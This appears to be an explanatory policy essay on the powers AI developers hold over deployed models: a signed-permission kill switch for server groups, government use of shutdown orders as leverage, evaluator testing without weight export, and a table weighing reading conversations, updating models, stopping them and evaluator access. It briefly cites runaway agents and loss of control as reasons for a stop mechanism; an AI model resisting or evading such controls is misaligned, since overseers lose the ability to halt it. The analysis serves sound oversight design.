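1. Every 10 seconds, a controller signs a short permission for a group of servers to keep running for another 30 seconds.
2. Each server checks the signature and the time.
3. If no new permission arrives, the server stops producing output.

The controller has no key to decrypt the prompts and cannot install software, so whoever takes it over can stop the model but cannot read or change anything. The servers stop within 30 seconds even if someone destroys the controller. But an attacker or a faulty cable can also shut down the service.

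The easiest way to widen this control is to issue permissions per account instead of per group of servers. The AI Kill Switch Act would require something similar, because companies would need to be able to suspend any user the department identified as likely to break the law or the company's terms. After a shutdown order, the company would also have to preserve the model's weights and telemetry (operating records), and a later order could demand both.

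Even a control that stops everybody gives a government bargaining power. Mayer Brown notes that on 26 June, two weeks after the export-control order, the Commerce Department let selected partners use Mythos 5 again, but not Fable 5. By the time the department lifted all the restrictions, Anthropic had promised the government more access to future models. A developer could require several people in different countries to agree before a shutdown, but this would slow the response to a real emergency.

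### Tests that never yield a copy

An evaluator can test a model by sending prompts to the developer's servers. A million answers of 1,000 tokens each come to about 4 gigabytes of text, or 0.4% of the size of a one-terabyte model. Nobody can reconstruct the weights from that text, but someone could use it to train an imitation.

Good evaluators will ask to do more than query the public version of a model. They may want to switch off its safeguards to find out what it could do after a jailbreak, or retrain it to see how easily retraining removes them. The developer can run both tests on its own machines, but the tests create an unrestricted version that an agency could order it to keep running, so the developer should delete that version when the tests end.

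Classified tests are harder to arrange, because the government may not want the developer to see the questions. The government's simplest solution is to run a copy of the model on its own network, which gives it the weights. Protected hardware could in principle hide the questions from the developer and the weights from the government, if both trusted the chips. The European Commission can also request source code, so its evaluations could go well beyond prompts and answers.

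### Choosing what to keep

A developer that runs a private model on its own servers has the strongest reason to keep the ability to stop the model, because a runaway agent can do damage within minutes. It could most easily give up the ability to read old conversations, since automated checks can replace part of that ability.

| Power | Reason to keep it | Reason to remove it | Compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
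| Reading conversations | Detects misuse spread over many accounts, and can solve serious crimes | Courts and thieves can obtain whatever the developer can read | Automated checks by a publicly logged program, with short retention under the customer's key |
| Changing a deployed model | Repairs jailbreaks and other faults | An order can use the same route to add surveillance or remove safeguards | Public log of every change, and time for customers to test new versions |
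| Stopping a model | Ends an attack or a loss of control | A government can cut off users or use the threat as leverage | A control that stops whole groups of servers and has no access to prompts or weights |
| Showing it to an evaluator | Provides evidence that does not depend on the developer's word | Evaluators may obtain sensitive details or demand a copy | Tests on the developer's machines, with a fixed end date and no export of weights |
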